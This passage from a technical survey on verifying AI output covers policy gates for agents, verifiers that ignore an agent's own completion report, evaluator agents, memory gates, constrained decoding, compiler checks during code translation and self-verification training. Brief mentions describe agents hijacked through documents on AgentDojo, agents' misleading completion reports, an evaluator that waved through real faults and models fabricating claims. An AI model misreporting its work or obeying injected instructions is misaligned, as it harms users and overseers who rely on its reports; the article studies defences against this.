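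The rules that survived greatly reduced policy violations. With the gate, the share of the airline agent's changes to company data that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%, as measured by a separate set of hand-written rules. In the shop, violations fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The airline agent also became more reliable: more of its tasks succeeded on every attempt when each was tried two, three or four times. In the airline tasks, a violation usually spoils the final booking record, so blocking it gives the agent a chance to do the task properly. The shop agent's success rate did not change significantly.

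Yu and colleagues then compared the compiled rules with a model that read the conversation before each change to the data:

| | Compiled rules | Model as verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls in 250 conversations | 0 | 347 |
| Average length of a conversation | 21.3 seconds | 37.1 seconds |
| Tasks completed on a single attempt | 47.6% | 47.2% |
| Tasks completed on all five attempts | 32% | 38% |

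The compiled rules took about three microseconds per decision. Neither difference in task success is significant, but there were only 50 tasks. On the five-attempt measure, the results are compatible with the model verifier being anywhere from 6 points worse to 18 points better. The experiment clearly shows that the compiled gate is faster, but not that it is as good. The model verifier's quality also depended heavily on the model. With a model that ran on local hardware, the five-attempt figure fell to 16%, significantly below the figure for the compiled rules.

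Fixed rules can also block legitimate work. The airline gate blocked some cabin upgrades that the policy allows. On AgentDojo, a benchmark where outsiders try to hijack an agent through the documents it reads, a legitimate request can have the same structure as an attack. In one group of tasks, the gate lowered the agent's task success by up to 76 percentage points, even without an attack. It also let through some payments that an attacker had prompted, because the recipients were people the customer had paid before.

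### Cheap checks before expensive ones

A designer can use both programs and models. Afoud and Wu run program checks first and send only what passes to model judges. This avoids paying for a model to find obvious faults, such as an empty answer or a plan that refers to a missing step, and leaves the model to consider whether the evidence supports the answer.

One experiment compared agents with and without verification on five questions that each required four linked facts, using a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Agents without verification answered none of them and kept searching until they hit a step limit or the provider cut them off. An agent with program checks answered four correctly and declined to answer the fifth. Across all the agents tested, program checks led to eight of the nine corrections without any model calls.

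The sample is tiny, and verification may not explain the result. The verified agents also had a program that blocked identical repeated actions, which alone could have ended the fruitless searching. Afoud and Wu point out this problem and plan to test the two parts separately.

The model judges added little. One rejected every plan because none guaranteed what a search would find, which no plan could do. The judges led to only one correction, to an answer that still contained a placeholder, and three lines of code were later enough to catch that error. Afoud and Wu recommend using a model judge during development and turning each fault it keeps finding into a program check.

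Their experiment also shows how a chain can go wrong even though every step passes its own check. One question was about a navigator who had explored the east coast of a certain continent. The second step of the plan returned a person's name, but the third step was meant to find who had explored the east coast of "the region" from the second step. Each answer was present, had the expected form and appeared in a source, so they all passed. A simple program could have detected that the third step needed a place and had received a person, but the pilot had no check on how the steps fitted together.

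### Checking the result instead of the agent's account

An agent's report that it has finished can mislead a verifier. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) keeps that report from the verifier at the gate. Its agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, carries out long tasks on a desktop computer. When the agent declares a task finished, a fresh model call acts as the verifier. It receives only the original instructions and access to the machine, with editing blocked, and can't see the agent's plan, messages or reasons for stopping. If the verifier finds a fault, the agent goes back to work, for up to three rounds.

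In one task, the agent had to import 14 events into a calendar. The file in the downloads folder was complete, but the calendar contained only eight events. The gate caught the discrepancy because it checked the calendar. A verifier that relied on the agent's report, or checked only the file, could have missed it.

The gate was much worse at finding other kinds of error. Of 108 tasks, 105 reached it, with these final results:

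| | Task fully successful | Task not fully successful |
|---|---|---|
| Gate passed it | 28 | 68 |
| Gate rejected it | 1 | 8 |

The gate's false positive rate was 89% (68 out of 76). Of the tasks that passed, 29.2% were fully successful, compared with 27.6% of all tasks that reached the gate. As a final filter, the gate produced a verifier gain of only about 1.5 points.

The gate helped more by sending work back. The agent retried 28 tasks after a rejection, and six of them fully succeeded. When Yang and colleagues removed the gate, the share of fully successful tasks fell from 26.9% to 23.1%, or by about four tasks. The drop is small, but it is consistent with most of the gate's benefit coming from retries.

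Most of the errors the gate missed were wrong values or misread instructions. The gate could confirm that a spreadsheet existed and that the agent had saved it, but if it misread the source as the agent had, it arrived at the same wrong number. Hiding the agent's account therefore doesn't make the verifier fully independent. Yang and colleagues accepted this weakness in exchange for a single gate that works on every task, without a separate checking program for each one.

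### Anthropic's application builder

In March 2026, Anthropic described a more elaborate set of gates for building web applications. A planner agent expanded a request of a few sentences into a full specification. A generator agent built the application one feature at a time, in blocks of work called sprints. After each sprint, an evaluator agent clicked through the running application as a user would.

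The specification was deliberately general, so before each sprint the generator and evaluator agreed on what the finished feature had to do. One sprint for a game-making program had 27 criteria for the level editor. The evaluator graded the result on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade fell below its minimum, the evaluator sent the sprint back with a list of faults.

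The evaluator was too lenient at first, despite the strict thresholds. It would find a real fault, dismiss it as unimportant and approve the work, and its testing was superficial. The engineer behind the project spent several rounds reading its logs, finding judgments they disagreed with and rewriting its instructions. This was easier than making the generator critical of its own work, though the improved evaluator still missed faults in features it hadn't explored thoroughly.

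Building the game-making program this way cost over 20 times as much as giving the same request to a single agent. In the single agent's version, the characters appeared on screen but did not respond to the controls. In the more expensive version, the game could be played, although its physics were rough and one level had a wall too high to jump. This was a single comparison, and the planning also differed because the expensive version was built from a 16-feature specification, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the gates.

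A related experiment on web page design suggests that written criteria can help before any gate applies them. Both agents received the same criteria, and the first drafts were better than those from a plain request. Later rounds improved the pages further, but the engineer regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. On matters of taste, it may be safer to keep earlier versions than to assume that the last one the evaluator approved is the best.

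When Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, the engineer dropped the sprints and moved the evaluator to the end of the build. The new model worked coherently for more than two hours without sprints. A music production program built this way took about four hours and cost $124. The evaluator still found serious gaps, including audio clips that the user couldn't move and a record button that recorded nothing.

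Anthropic concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost when the task is beyond what the generator can do reliably alone. On easier work, the evaluator finds little to correct. Developers should therefore test their gates again whenever they change models, because a gate that was essential for one model may add little except expense for the next.

### Errors that gates leave behind

Blocking bad output doesn't teach the generator to produce less of it. In *VERITYGATE*, Gupta (2026) studied a system in which a program chose the best credit cards for a customer and a language model explained the choice. Four program checks tested whether each claim cited real evidence, cited the right type of evidence, used permitted names and gave exact numbers. The system deleted any claim that failed. Gupta describes this as filtering and notes that the model "continues to fabricate".

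The system could also return failed claims to the model for one round of repair:

| Model | Claims that passed, before and after repair | Passing claims per explanation, before and after repair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.7% → 28.0% | 1.60 → 1.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.1% → 41.3% | 4.29 → 3.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% → 54.3% | 7.15 → 6.67 |

For Llama and Claude, the pass rate rose slightly, but the user received fewer verified claims. This may be partly because the system kept whichever version, original or repaired, had fewer failed claims, which favours versions with fewer claims overall. Even after repair, about a quarter of GPT-4o-mini's explanations contained no verified claims.

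These figures overstate how often the models made things up. Most of the remaining failures involved the wrong type of evidence, and a claim could fail for writing "2400.0" instead of "2400.00". The gate could also miss things the models did make up, which is more worrying. It checked only the list of names and numbers that the model supplied with each claim, not the sentence that the customer would see, so anything the model left off the list went unchecked.

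When a gate protects an agent's memory, a mistake can last much longer, because the agent may reuse the stored lesson in many later tasks. Qi, Xu and Li (2026) warn in *When Not to Write Memory* that repetition is poor evidence for a lesson. Five agents may report the same thing because they all copied it from one outdated note.

Qi and colleagues examined 133 lessons that their system had extracted from public records of coding agents at work. A verification gate had passed 11 of them. Two people reviewed every lesson and resolved their disagreements. They rejected all 11 and approved none of the other 122, though they set 19 of those aside for further review. The gate had accepted routine test messages, lists of files and an agent's commentary on its own debugging as proof that a lesson was true and reusable. Qi and colleagues had deliberately selected difficult cases, so the result doesn't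 measure how often memory gates fail in ordinary use, but it shows that evidence can look like verification without supporting the claim. *Compiled Memory* has a similar weakness, because its last check requires a lesson to share only two significant keywords with the episode it came from.

Sending doubtful lessons to people reduces these errors, but takes time. In another test, on 120 lessons from their own project, Qi and colleagues compared three rules:

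| Rule | Promoted lessons that were unsafe to store | Lessons sent to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Count sources and check the scope | 37.1% | 4% |
| Estimate how independent the evidence is | 3.2% | 69% |
| Send every lesson without independent evidence to a person | 3.3% | 49% |

The elaborate second rule was no safer than the simple third one and created more work for people.

A gate's verdict also doesn't have to be final. *MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) fully admits a lesson only if a model verifier gives it at least 0.70 for quality and the system's confidence is at least 0.60. Weaker lessons can wait on a provisional list, and failed attempts can become warnings. The scores stay attached to each lesson, and the system later uses them to decide which lessons to retrieve, which to rely on when two conflict and which to retire. Keeping the scores gave better results than using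 the verifier only at entry in all 16 combinations of four models and four benchmarks.

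## The case for checking while the text is being generated

A gate can reject a mistake only after the stage is complete. By then the model has written the rest of the stage with the mistake in its input. In-generation verification aims to catch the mistake sooner, so that the system can remove it before the model builds on it.

Code translation shows why checking during generation could matter. According to *Scalable Validated Code Translation of Entire Projects Using Large Language Models*, when a model translates a project one fragment at a time and gets a fragment wrong, it often fits later fragments to the faulty one so that everything compiles, even if the program no longer behaves like the original. A test may expose the fault only when another part of the project uses that fragment. Repairing it then can break other parts, and the model may get stuck repairing its own repairs.

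Checking text during generation helps only if the verifier can judge unfinished text and the system can act on the result. Developers have tried this with single tokens, reasoning steps, and statements and blocks of code.

### Blocking invalid tokens

In constrained decoding, a program rules out tokens before the system picks one. For each possible next token, it works out whether any valid output could begin with the text so far plus that token. If not, it masks the token, which means setting its probability to zero. The system then rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens:

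new probability of a valid token = its old probability / total old probability of all valid tokens

*PICARD* (Scholak, Schucher and Bahdanau, 2021) checks the output of models that turn questions into SQL, a language for querying databases, as they generate it. At each step, PICARD adds each of the model's few most probable tokens to the query so far. A parser then checks each partial query's spelling and grammar, and compares its table and column names with the database. PICARD excludes any token that fails these checks.

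In one example, a user wanted the email, cell phone and home phone of each professional. The model wrote `cell_phone` instead of the column's actual name, `cell_number`, and PICARD blocked it. In another example, the model selected `maker` and `model` from a table that didn't contain both columns. PICARD could reject this query only after the model had named the table, because SQL queries list the columns first.

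With a T5 model of 3 billion parameters, PICARD cut the share of queries that failed to run from 12% to 2%. On the Spider benchmark, the share that returned the right results rose from 74.4% to 79.3%. The average time per query rose from 2.5 to 3.1 seconds. These were leading results in 2021, from a model that is small by current standards.

One experiment by Scholak and colleagues is still unusually informative because it changed only the timing of the checks, running them either at every token or only when the model tried to end the query. The late checks helped, but much less than the early ones. A search that checks late wastes some of its limited places on queries that are already invalid. The gap began to close only when the search kept many partial queries at once.

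Even with PICARD, about a fifth of the queries returned the wrong results, though only 2% failed to run. The parser can confirm that a column exists, but not that it is the one the user asked for. *ChopChop* extends constrained decoding from grammar to some properties of a program's meaning, such as type safety, but someone still has to specify the property formally.

Masks are also awkward to build because a model's tokens don't line up with the words of a programming language. One token may hold half a keyword or parts of two. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) names this mismatch as the main source of complexity. Most developers no longer have to handle it themselves, because common software for running models, such as vLLM and SGLang, includes masking tools.

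### How masks distort a model's choices

A mask depends on whether a valid continuation exists, not on how likely the model is to write it. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with strings of five binary digits. Suppose the model picks 0 or 1 with equal probability each time, and the grammar accepts only 00000 and the strings that start with 1. If the system generated strings freely and threw away the invalid ones, each of the 17 valid strings would make up 1/17 of the results, or about 6%. With a mask, the first digit is 0 half the time, and after that the mask allows only zeros, so 00000 makes up half of the results.

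The same thing can happen in real code. Li, Li and Li (2025), in *AdapTrack*, asked a model to complete a function that calculates the rank of a matrix with version 2.0 of the PyTorch library. The model's first choice was a function that no longer existed in that version:

| Completion | Available in PyTorch 2.0 | Probability without mask | Probability with mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| `matrix_rank` | No | 57.44% | 0% |
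| `linalg.matrix_rank` | Yes | 19.21% | 20.12% |
| `matrix_power` | Yes | 0.20% | 57.70% |

The mask allowed the model to write `matrix_` because `matrix_power` is a valid function. The model then gave `rank` a probability of 99.59%, but the mask blocked it, so the model wrote `power` instead, producing valid code that computes the wrong thing. Without the mask, the model's probability for the correct function was almost 100 times its probability for `matrix_power`.

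Li and colleagues fix this by letting the system go back. When the mask removes most of the probability that follows a token, their method recalculates how likely that token should have been. In this example, the probability of starting with `matrix` falls from 60.46% to 0.55%, so the system nearly always deletes it and tries another beginning. This improved accuracy over ordinary masking by up to 38.9% on real examples with the same kind of problem, and by less than 8% on two general coding benchmarks.

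As another remedy, Özgü and colleagues train a small model to estimate how likely each allowed token is to lead to a valid output, and adjust the probabilities accordingly. Their method took at most 1.25 times as long as plain masking, while one that repeatedly resamples took up to 20 times as long. *GrammarRL* (2026) keeps the mask on during training and rewards the generator for good complete outputs, so that it learns to write well under the constraint.

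### Ranking partial solutions

Most reasoning mistakes don't violate a grammar, so a program can't mask them, but a verifier can filter them out through beam search. *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026) divides each round into expansion, where the generator writes n possible next steps for each of k partial solutions, and pruning, where the system keeps the k highest-scoring candidates.

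Take this problem: a shop cuts the price of an $80 coat by 25% and then adds 10% sales tax, so what does the customer pay? Suppose k and n are both 2, and the system already holds these partial solutions:

- A: "The discount is 25% of $80, which is $20."
- B: "After the discount, 75% of the price remains."

One round, with made-up scores, might go like this:

| Continues | Proposed next step | Score | Result |
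|---|---|---|---|
| A | "The reduced price is $80 − $20 = $60." | 0.94 | Keep |
| A | "The tax is 10% of $80, which is $8." | 0.22 | Discard |
| B | "75% of $80 is $60." | 0.91 | Keep |
| B | "With tax, the customer pays 75% + 10% = 85%." | 0.15 | Discard |

The next round starts from the two remaining candidates, so the generator never builds on the mistakes about tax. But if the verifier had scored the first tax mistake at 0.95, that mistake would have displaced the correct continuation of B, and ordinary beam search never returns to a discarded candidate.

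The scores often come from a process reward model. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* tested several in a search that kept four partial solutions and wrote up to 12 continuations of each, giving up to 48 candidates to rank per round. At this largest setting, the paper's own verifier did 4.9% better on two maths benchmarks than one trained only on final answers. A verifier trained on automatically generated step labels did much worse than either, so the search's results depend on the verifier. A system can also use the generator itself to score partial solutions, by asking it whether they look correct or by using the probabilities it gave to its tokens.

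A step can look reasonable and still not lead to a correct solution. Lookahead search, in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024), addresses this by having the generator write a few steps beyond each candidate step. The verifier scores the end of that continuation, and the system uses the score to decide whether to keep the candidate. *GPRM* (2026) extends the continuation to the end of the solution. The generator completes eight solutions from the current point, and the verifier judges the next step of each in light of everything that follows. The system keeps one step that the verifier judged correct and starts again from there, so the verdict still changes what the generator writes next. Using finished solutions gives the verifier much more evidence, but it also gives up much of the computation that an early check was supposed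 to save.

*Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025) scores steps before they are complete. The generator begins many steps and finishes only those whose openings score well. The paper reports that this greatly reduces computation without reducing accuracy.

### Decoding Time Verification

A compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, gives more reliable verdicts than a trained scorer and explains what it found wrong. However, it expects a complete program. Zhou, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiers in the Loop*, developed Decoding Time Verification (DTV) to use a compiler while a model is still translating code. It works as follows:

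1. **Generate.** The model writes until it reaches a structural boundary, such as the end of a statement, block or function.
2. **Render.** A program closes any open brackets and turns the partial translation into a file that the compiler can read.
3. **Check.** The compiler examines the file. DTV ignores errors that later code may resolve, such as a call to a function that the model hasn't written yet.
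4. **Commit.** If there are no other errors, DTV saves the text so far as a checkpoint.
5. **Roll back.** If there is an error, DTV returns to the last checkpoint and gives the model the compiler's message. At first it inserts the message as a comment in the code. If that fails, it asks for a minimal patch.
6. **Widen.** If the same error keeps coming back, DTV deletes the enclosing block, or the whole function if no block is open, and the model rewrites it.
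7. **Stop.** If the error still persists, DTV ends the attempt. An outer loop can then start a new one with the remaining error messages.

The widening step is there because the line with the error is not always the line that needs to change. Zhou and colleagues give an example from Rust, which in outline looks like this:

```rust
consume(message);
println!("{}", message);
```

In Rust, each value has one owner. If one line passes `message` to the function `consume`, the next line can no longer print it. The compiler reports an error in the second line, but by then it is too late to copy `message`. The first line has to pass a copy, with `consume(message.clone())`.

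DTV committed the first line because nothing was wrong with it when the model wrote it. Rewriting only the second line can't solve the problem. After several failures, DTV deletes the whole block, which lets the model change both lines. A commit is therefore provisional. It shows that the code compiles so far, but not that the rest of the program can be built on it as the translation requires.

### Results at the same token budget

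Zhou and colleagues tested DTV on translating 300 C programs into Rust and 150 JavaScript packages into TypeScript, which adds explicit types. They used Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. In the baseline, the same model wrote a complete program, received the error messages and tried again. Both methods could generate at most 16 tokens for each token of source code, including deleted tokens. A Rust translation passed if it compiled, and a TypeScript translation also had to include the required type annotations.

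| Method | Rust: passed | Rust: tokens per source token | TypeScript: passed | TypeScript: tokens per source token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no early checks | 16.3% | 1.55 | 4.7% | 1.10 |
| One attempt with DTV | 47.0% | 2.00 | 21.3% | 2.77 |
| Repeated attempts, no early checks | 72.3% | 7.18 | 33.3% | 11.48 |
| Repeated attempts with DTV | 82.0% | 5.28 | 46.0% | 10.11 |

Comparing single attempts gives DTV an advantage, because the model gets error messages during its attempt and the baseline model gets none. Comparing repeated attempts is fairer, and DTV still passed more programs and used fewer tokens. However, timing was not the only difference, because the model with DTV also received many more check results, each about a smaller piece of code. For each Rust program, DTV made about 208 checks during generation, while the baseline compiled a finished program about five times.

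Sampling more programs was less effective than DTV. On a subset of 200 Rust translations, the baseline model produced 32 independent candidates for each, and at least one compiled in 44.5% of cases. DTV reached 84.5% with about a fifth of the tokens. For TypeScript, best-of-N sampling stayed at 7% whether there was one candidate or 32, probably because the model left out the same types every time. Zhou and colleagues also tested S*, which develops several candidates in parallel and repairs each using compiler messages. With eight candidates and three rounds, S* passed 75.5% of the Rust cases and used 4.7 times as many tokens as DTV, which passed 84.5% of the same cases. On TypeScript, S* passed 33% and used twice as many tokens as DTV, which passed 50% of the same cases.

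DTV also helped a stronger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which went from 92% to 97% in Rust and from 57% to 66% in TypeScript. The exception was Gemma-4-E4B in Rust, where DTV was ahead at small budgets but behind at the full budget, with 86.0% of programs passing compared with 93.5% for the baseline. When simple retries already solve almost everything, local repairs can use up tokens that would be more useful for a fresh start.

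Generating fewer tokens does not always take less time. DTV took 0.79 times as long as the baseline in Rust, but 1.85 times as long in TypeScript. A Rust check takes about 0.05 seconds, while the two TypeScript checking programs take 1.8 seconds together. DTV ran them about 260 times per package, which took roughly 470 seconds and accounts for most of the extra time. Running the two programs in parallel would help, but DTV would still be slower than the baseline, based on Zhou and colleagues' estimate of the time per check. With the larger Qwen model, which takes longer to generate each token, the ratios fell to 0.57 in Rust and 1.26 in TypeScript.

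### Which parts of the loop matter

Zhou and colleagues removed parts of DTV one at a time and reran it on 100 Rust translations, still allowing repeated attempts:

| Version | Passed | Passed on first attempt | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DTV | 85% | 44% | 3,580 |
| No widening beyond the current statement | 79% | 44% | 3,623 |
| No error messages during generation | 74% | 21% | 4,138 |
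| Stop at the first error and start a new attempt | 70% | 14% | 4,417 |

The version in the last row detects errors just as early but discards the attempt instead of repairing it. Its 70% is no better than the baseline's 72.3% on the full set of 300 programs. Detecting errors early seems to help little unless the system can keep the good text and repair the rest.

Compiler error messages also help the model repair its mistakes. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues returned to 81 failures and gave the model one chance to repair each. It succeeded in 44.4% of cases when it saw the compiler's message, and in 27.2% when the system only made the failed wording less likely, as an earlier method called ROCODE does.

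The benefit of widening is less certain, because the six-point difference could be due to chance and widening helped in some cases but hurt in others. In one program, the model had to declare a variable as changeable several lines before the error. Full DTV widened its rollback and finished after 652 tokens, while the version without widening used all 3,600 of its allowed tokens on the wrong statement. In another program, DTV deleted a whole function over a local error and never recovered.

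DTV helped less when the necessary change was away from the reported error. Zhou and colleagues estimated where each repair belonged by looking at which lines the baseline model changed on its second attempt. In Rust, a single DTV attempt fixed 50% of the failed programs when all the changes were on lines with reported errors, 43.5% when only some were, and 29.6% when none were. The first group had only 12 programs and the last 27, so the exact rates are uncertain. In TypeScript, the rate was 29.3% when all the changes were on lines with reported errors and 11.9% when only some were. Only two TypeScript programs had no changes on those lines.

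The same experiments directly test whether early checks stop errors from spreading. For programs that DTV rescued, Zhou and colleagues counted how many errors of the same kinds appeared with DTV and in the baseline's finished program. In TypeScript, the typical program had half as many with DTV. A missing type causes errors wherever the program uses the value, so correcting it early prevents the later ones. In Rust, the typical program had the same number either way, so DTV's large gain there must come mostly from repairs that are better informed and take less work, rather than from preventing later errors.

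### Programs that compile but behave wrongly

A translation that compiles can still behave differently from the original. Zhou and colleagues ran the C programs and their Rust translations on the same inputs and compared the outputs. Only 8.3% of DTV's translations compiled and matched the original on every test, compared with 9.3% for the baseline. That difference is small enough to be chance, but DTV's advantage of almost ten percentage points in compilation did not produce more working programs.

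DTV checked only whether the code compiled as the model wrote it, so nothing in the process selected for correct behaviour. Because the extra programs it got to compile might have been harder, Zhou and colleagues also compared the 195 programs that compiled with both methods. DTV's translations passed every test for 10.8% of these and the baseline's for 12.3%, again not a significant difference. They conclude that DTV did not make behaviour worse, but about nine in ten of the programs that passed its check were still wrong.

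The same problem is milder in TypeScript. When Zhou and colleagues rechecked the finished translations with strict type rules, DTV's pass rate fell from 46.0% to 26.7% and the baseline's from 33.3% to 20.7%. DTV's lead shrank from 12.7 to 6.0 percentage points.

Running behavioural tests inside the loop might help, but it would be harder, because a test usually needs a program that can run from start to finish, and a wrong output doesn't identify the line to repair. Zhou and colleagues have not tested DTV with checks of this kind.

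### What a developer needs

The developer must be able to stop the generator, delete text and continue from an earlier point. Closed models generally don't allow this, so Zhou and colleagues used models they could run themselves. To use masks, the developer needs access to the next-token probabilities or a provider that applies the mask for them.

The verifier has to accept partial output without treating every unfinished part as a mistake. DTV therefore needs a separate rendering program for each language and a list of errors to ignore until later. The system tries to repair code that is only incomplete if the list is too short, and if it is too long, real errors enter the context and are found only at the end. The checks must also be fast, since the system may run hundreds of them, and they work best when they report where the fault is.

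### Factual text and diffusion models

Factual writing also needs early checks, since Chakrabarti found that one unsupported claim makes the next more likely. A system can compare each sentence with a trusted document before the model writes another, and delete or revise it if the document doesn't support it. The sentence is a convenient unit because it usually contains a complete claim. But unlike a compiler, the verifier has to find the right document and interpret it, and it can remove a true statement by mistake. Machine translation allows checks at a finer scale, because the original text is always available. A trained model can estimate whether each translated word so far is good, and the system can combine this estimate with the generator's own probabilities.

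Diffusion language models need a different approach because they don't write from left to right. They start with a row of blank positions and fill them in over many rounds, taking the whole response into account each time. In standard decoding, they never change a position once they have filled it. The system could blank out a wrong token and have the model fill it again, but Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate*, found that this rarely works. They took 77 Sudoku puzzles that a model had failed and reopened exactly the cells that were wrong. The model then solved only six, because the surrounding text still supported the original mistakes. When they also reopened some of the earlier reasoning, going back equally far in every puzzle, the model solved 13. Using the correct answers to choose how far to go back in each puzzle raised this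 only to 15.

Their method, DiVR, therefore regenerates a whole block of 32 tokens. After each block, a verifier scores how likely the response is to end in a correct answer. If the score is below 0.5, the generator writes four alternative blocks, and the system keeps the one with the highest score, or the original if none scores higher. The system regenerates blocks at most three times per problem. The verifier uses the generator's network with a small trained addition, and learns from whether the generator's past answers were correct.

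DiVR raised the average accuracy of LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on school maths, from 35.3% to 43.4% on five maths and coding benchmarks. It used 1.9 to 3.5 times as much computation as generating a single answer. Two search methods that used the generator itself to evaluate partial responses were less accurate and used more computation. One ranked the responses by the model's confidence and reached 39.1%, and the other prompted the model to judge whether they were correct and reached 37.3%.

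Of the 154 wrong answers DiVR corrected on GSM8K, 114 involved replacing the first block. At this point, the verifier flagged 76% of the responses that would end wrong, but also 22% of those that would end right. These false alarms added computation, but could reduce accuracy only if the verifier also preferred a worse alternative. Oh and colleagues used the same verifier after generation to choose among four complete responses. This reached 44.9% accuracy, slightly higher than the early checks, with about four times the computation of a single answer.

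## The case for training the model to verify its own work

Checking text during generation usually requires a verifier that can judge unfinished text and a system that can stop the generator and delete tokens. A model that has learned to check its own reasoning needs neither, because it writes its checks as ordinary text using standard decoding. It can also decide when a check is worth making, whereas a program like DTV checks at every boundary it is set to check. Judging a solution and writing one may draw on the same skills, so learning to judge could also make the model better at reasoning. The disadvantage is that mistakes stay in the text, and the model has to override them.

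### Asking a model to check itself

The first attempts used prompts without extra training. In *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification* (2022), Weng, Zhu and colleagues had a model check its answers by working backwards. Suppose a shop has 12 apples and sells 5, and the model's answer is 7. The system hides the 12, adds that 7 apples are left, and prompts the model for the starting number. It ranks candidate answers by how often the model recovers the hidden numbers.

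Two methods from 2023 revise the answer instead of ranking candidates. In *Self-Refine*, a single model writes a draft, criticises it and rewrites it, several times if necessary. In *Chain-of-Verification*, the model drafts an answer, writes questions that test the facts in it, answers them and revises the draft. The model can answer the questions without seeing the draft, which makes it less likely to repeat the draft's mistakes.

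Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, argued that several reported gains came from the way researchers had set up their experiments. Some earlier studies had used oracle labels, meaning that the system compared each answer with the answer key and stopped as soon as the model was right. The model could then turn wrong answers into right ones, but never the reverse. Huang and colleagues ran up to two rounds of self-correction with these labels and without them:

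| Model and test | First answer | With oracle labels | Without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

The largest gain with oracle labels, on common-sense questions, is less impressive than it looks. Each question has five options, and the labels reveal when an answer is wrong. If GPT-3.5 had guessed at random among the remaining options, two extra attempts would have raised its score from 75.8% to about 88%.

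Without labels, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the maths problems. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to fix a wrong one. The size of the loss depended on the wording of the prompt, but no wording produced a gain. With one wording, GPT-4-Turbo fell only from 91.5% to 91.0% on 200 maths problems, a difference of one problem.

Another problem was that the first prompt sometimes gave less complete instructions than the later ones. *Self-Refine* had reported that scores rose from 44.0 to 67.0 on a task where the model must write a text that includes every concept on a long list. The feedback prompt explained this requirement more fully than the original prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put the full instruction in the original prompt, the first draft scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

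The same paper tested debate, in which copies of a model criticise each other's answers. With nine responses per problem, debate reached 83.0% accuracy on school maths, while a majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

Huang and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't reliably judge their own reasoning. Their experiments used models from 2023 and tested only prompting, so they don't show whether training can teach the skill. A later survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, concludes that large-scale fine-tuning enables self-correction.

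### Checking that emerged in DeepSeek-R1

The first widely noticed sign that a model could learn to check itself came from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and becomes more likely to produce those that earn a high reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) described a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero that learned this way without first imitating worked solutions. The model wrote 16 responses to each problem, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was right and the response had the required format, so the model was never directly rewarded for checking its work.

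The model nevertheless began to write long responses in which it went back over its work. Its accuracy on the AIME, a demanding high school math competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, while its use of words such as "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check" rose five- to sevenfold. In one response, partway through solving an equation with nested square roots, it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started the problem again.

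These counts are weak evidence of checking. The list also includes "but" and "however", which have many other uses, and the responses were getting longer, which may account for part of the rise. "Wait" became much more common after step 8,000 of training, but at step 8,200 DeepSeek-AI doubled the maximum response length, which also caused a jump in length and accuracy. The higher limit may therefore explain some of what looks like the model suddenly learning to check its work.

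The result is still some evidence that checking helps, because a reward for right answers would have been unlikely to train the model to spend so many tokens on useless checking. But the model could also have learned to write longer solutions for other reasons and picked up phrases about checking as a by-product. Rewarding correct verdicts directly is a way to make sure that the model learns to judge whether its work is correct.

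### A training loop with rewards for answers and verdicts

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, But Verify: A Self-Verification Approach to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, developed a method called RISE. Each round of training works as follows:

1. **Solve.** The model writes eight solutions to each maths problem in a batch.
2. **Score the answers.** A program compares each final answer with the answer key. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −0.5, and a response without an answer in the required box earns −1.
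3. **Judge.** The system selects some of these solutions and shows them to the model with the scoring rules. The model writes a critique of each and predicts its score.
4. **Score the verdicts.** The same program compares the prediction with the real score. A correct prediction earns 1, even if the solution was wrong.
5. **Update.** The system trains the model on the solutions and the verdicts together.

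One test problem asks for the smallest multiple of 30 that contains only the digits 0 and 2. A model trained only on answers gave 222, then checked this by noting that 222 is even and that its digits add to a multiple of 3. Both statements are true, but a multiple of 30 must also end in 0. In the loop above, this solution would receive −0.5, and the model would receive 1 for predicting that score. The model trained with RISE answered 2220 and checked both the final zero and the sum of the digits.

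The answer key is needed only during training. Afterwards, the model judges without one. Liu and colleagues compared RISE with the same training without verdicts. These are the results on 500 competition problems:

| Model size | Training rewards | Solutions right | Verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Answers only | 55.3% | 54.1% |
| 1.5 billion | Answers and verdicts | 54.6% | 75.9% |
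| 3 billion | Answers only | 64.2% | 64.9% |
| 3 billion | Answers and verdicts | 64.3% | 81.0% |
| 7 billion | Answers only | 74.5% | 75.9% |
| 7 billion | Answers and verdicts | 74.8% | 83.8% |

A verifier that approved every solution would be right as often as the solutions were. The models trained only on answers did about this well, so their verdicts gave almost no information. Training with RISE made the verdicts much more informative, but it raised the models' average accuracy at solving the problems by only 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points across five benchmarks.

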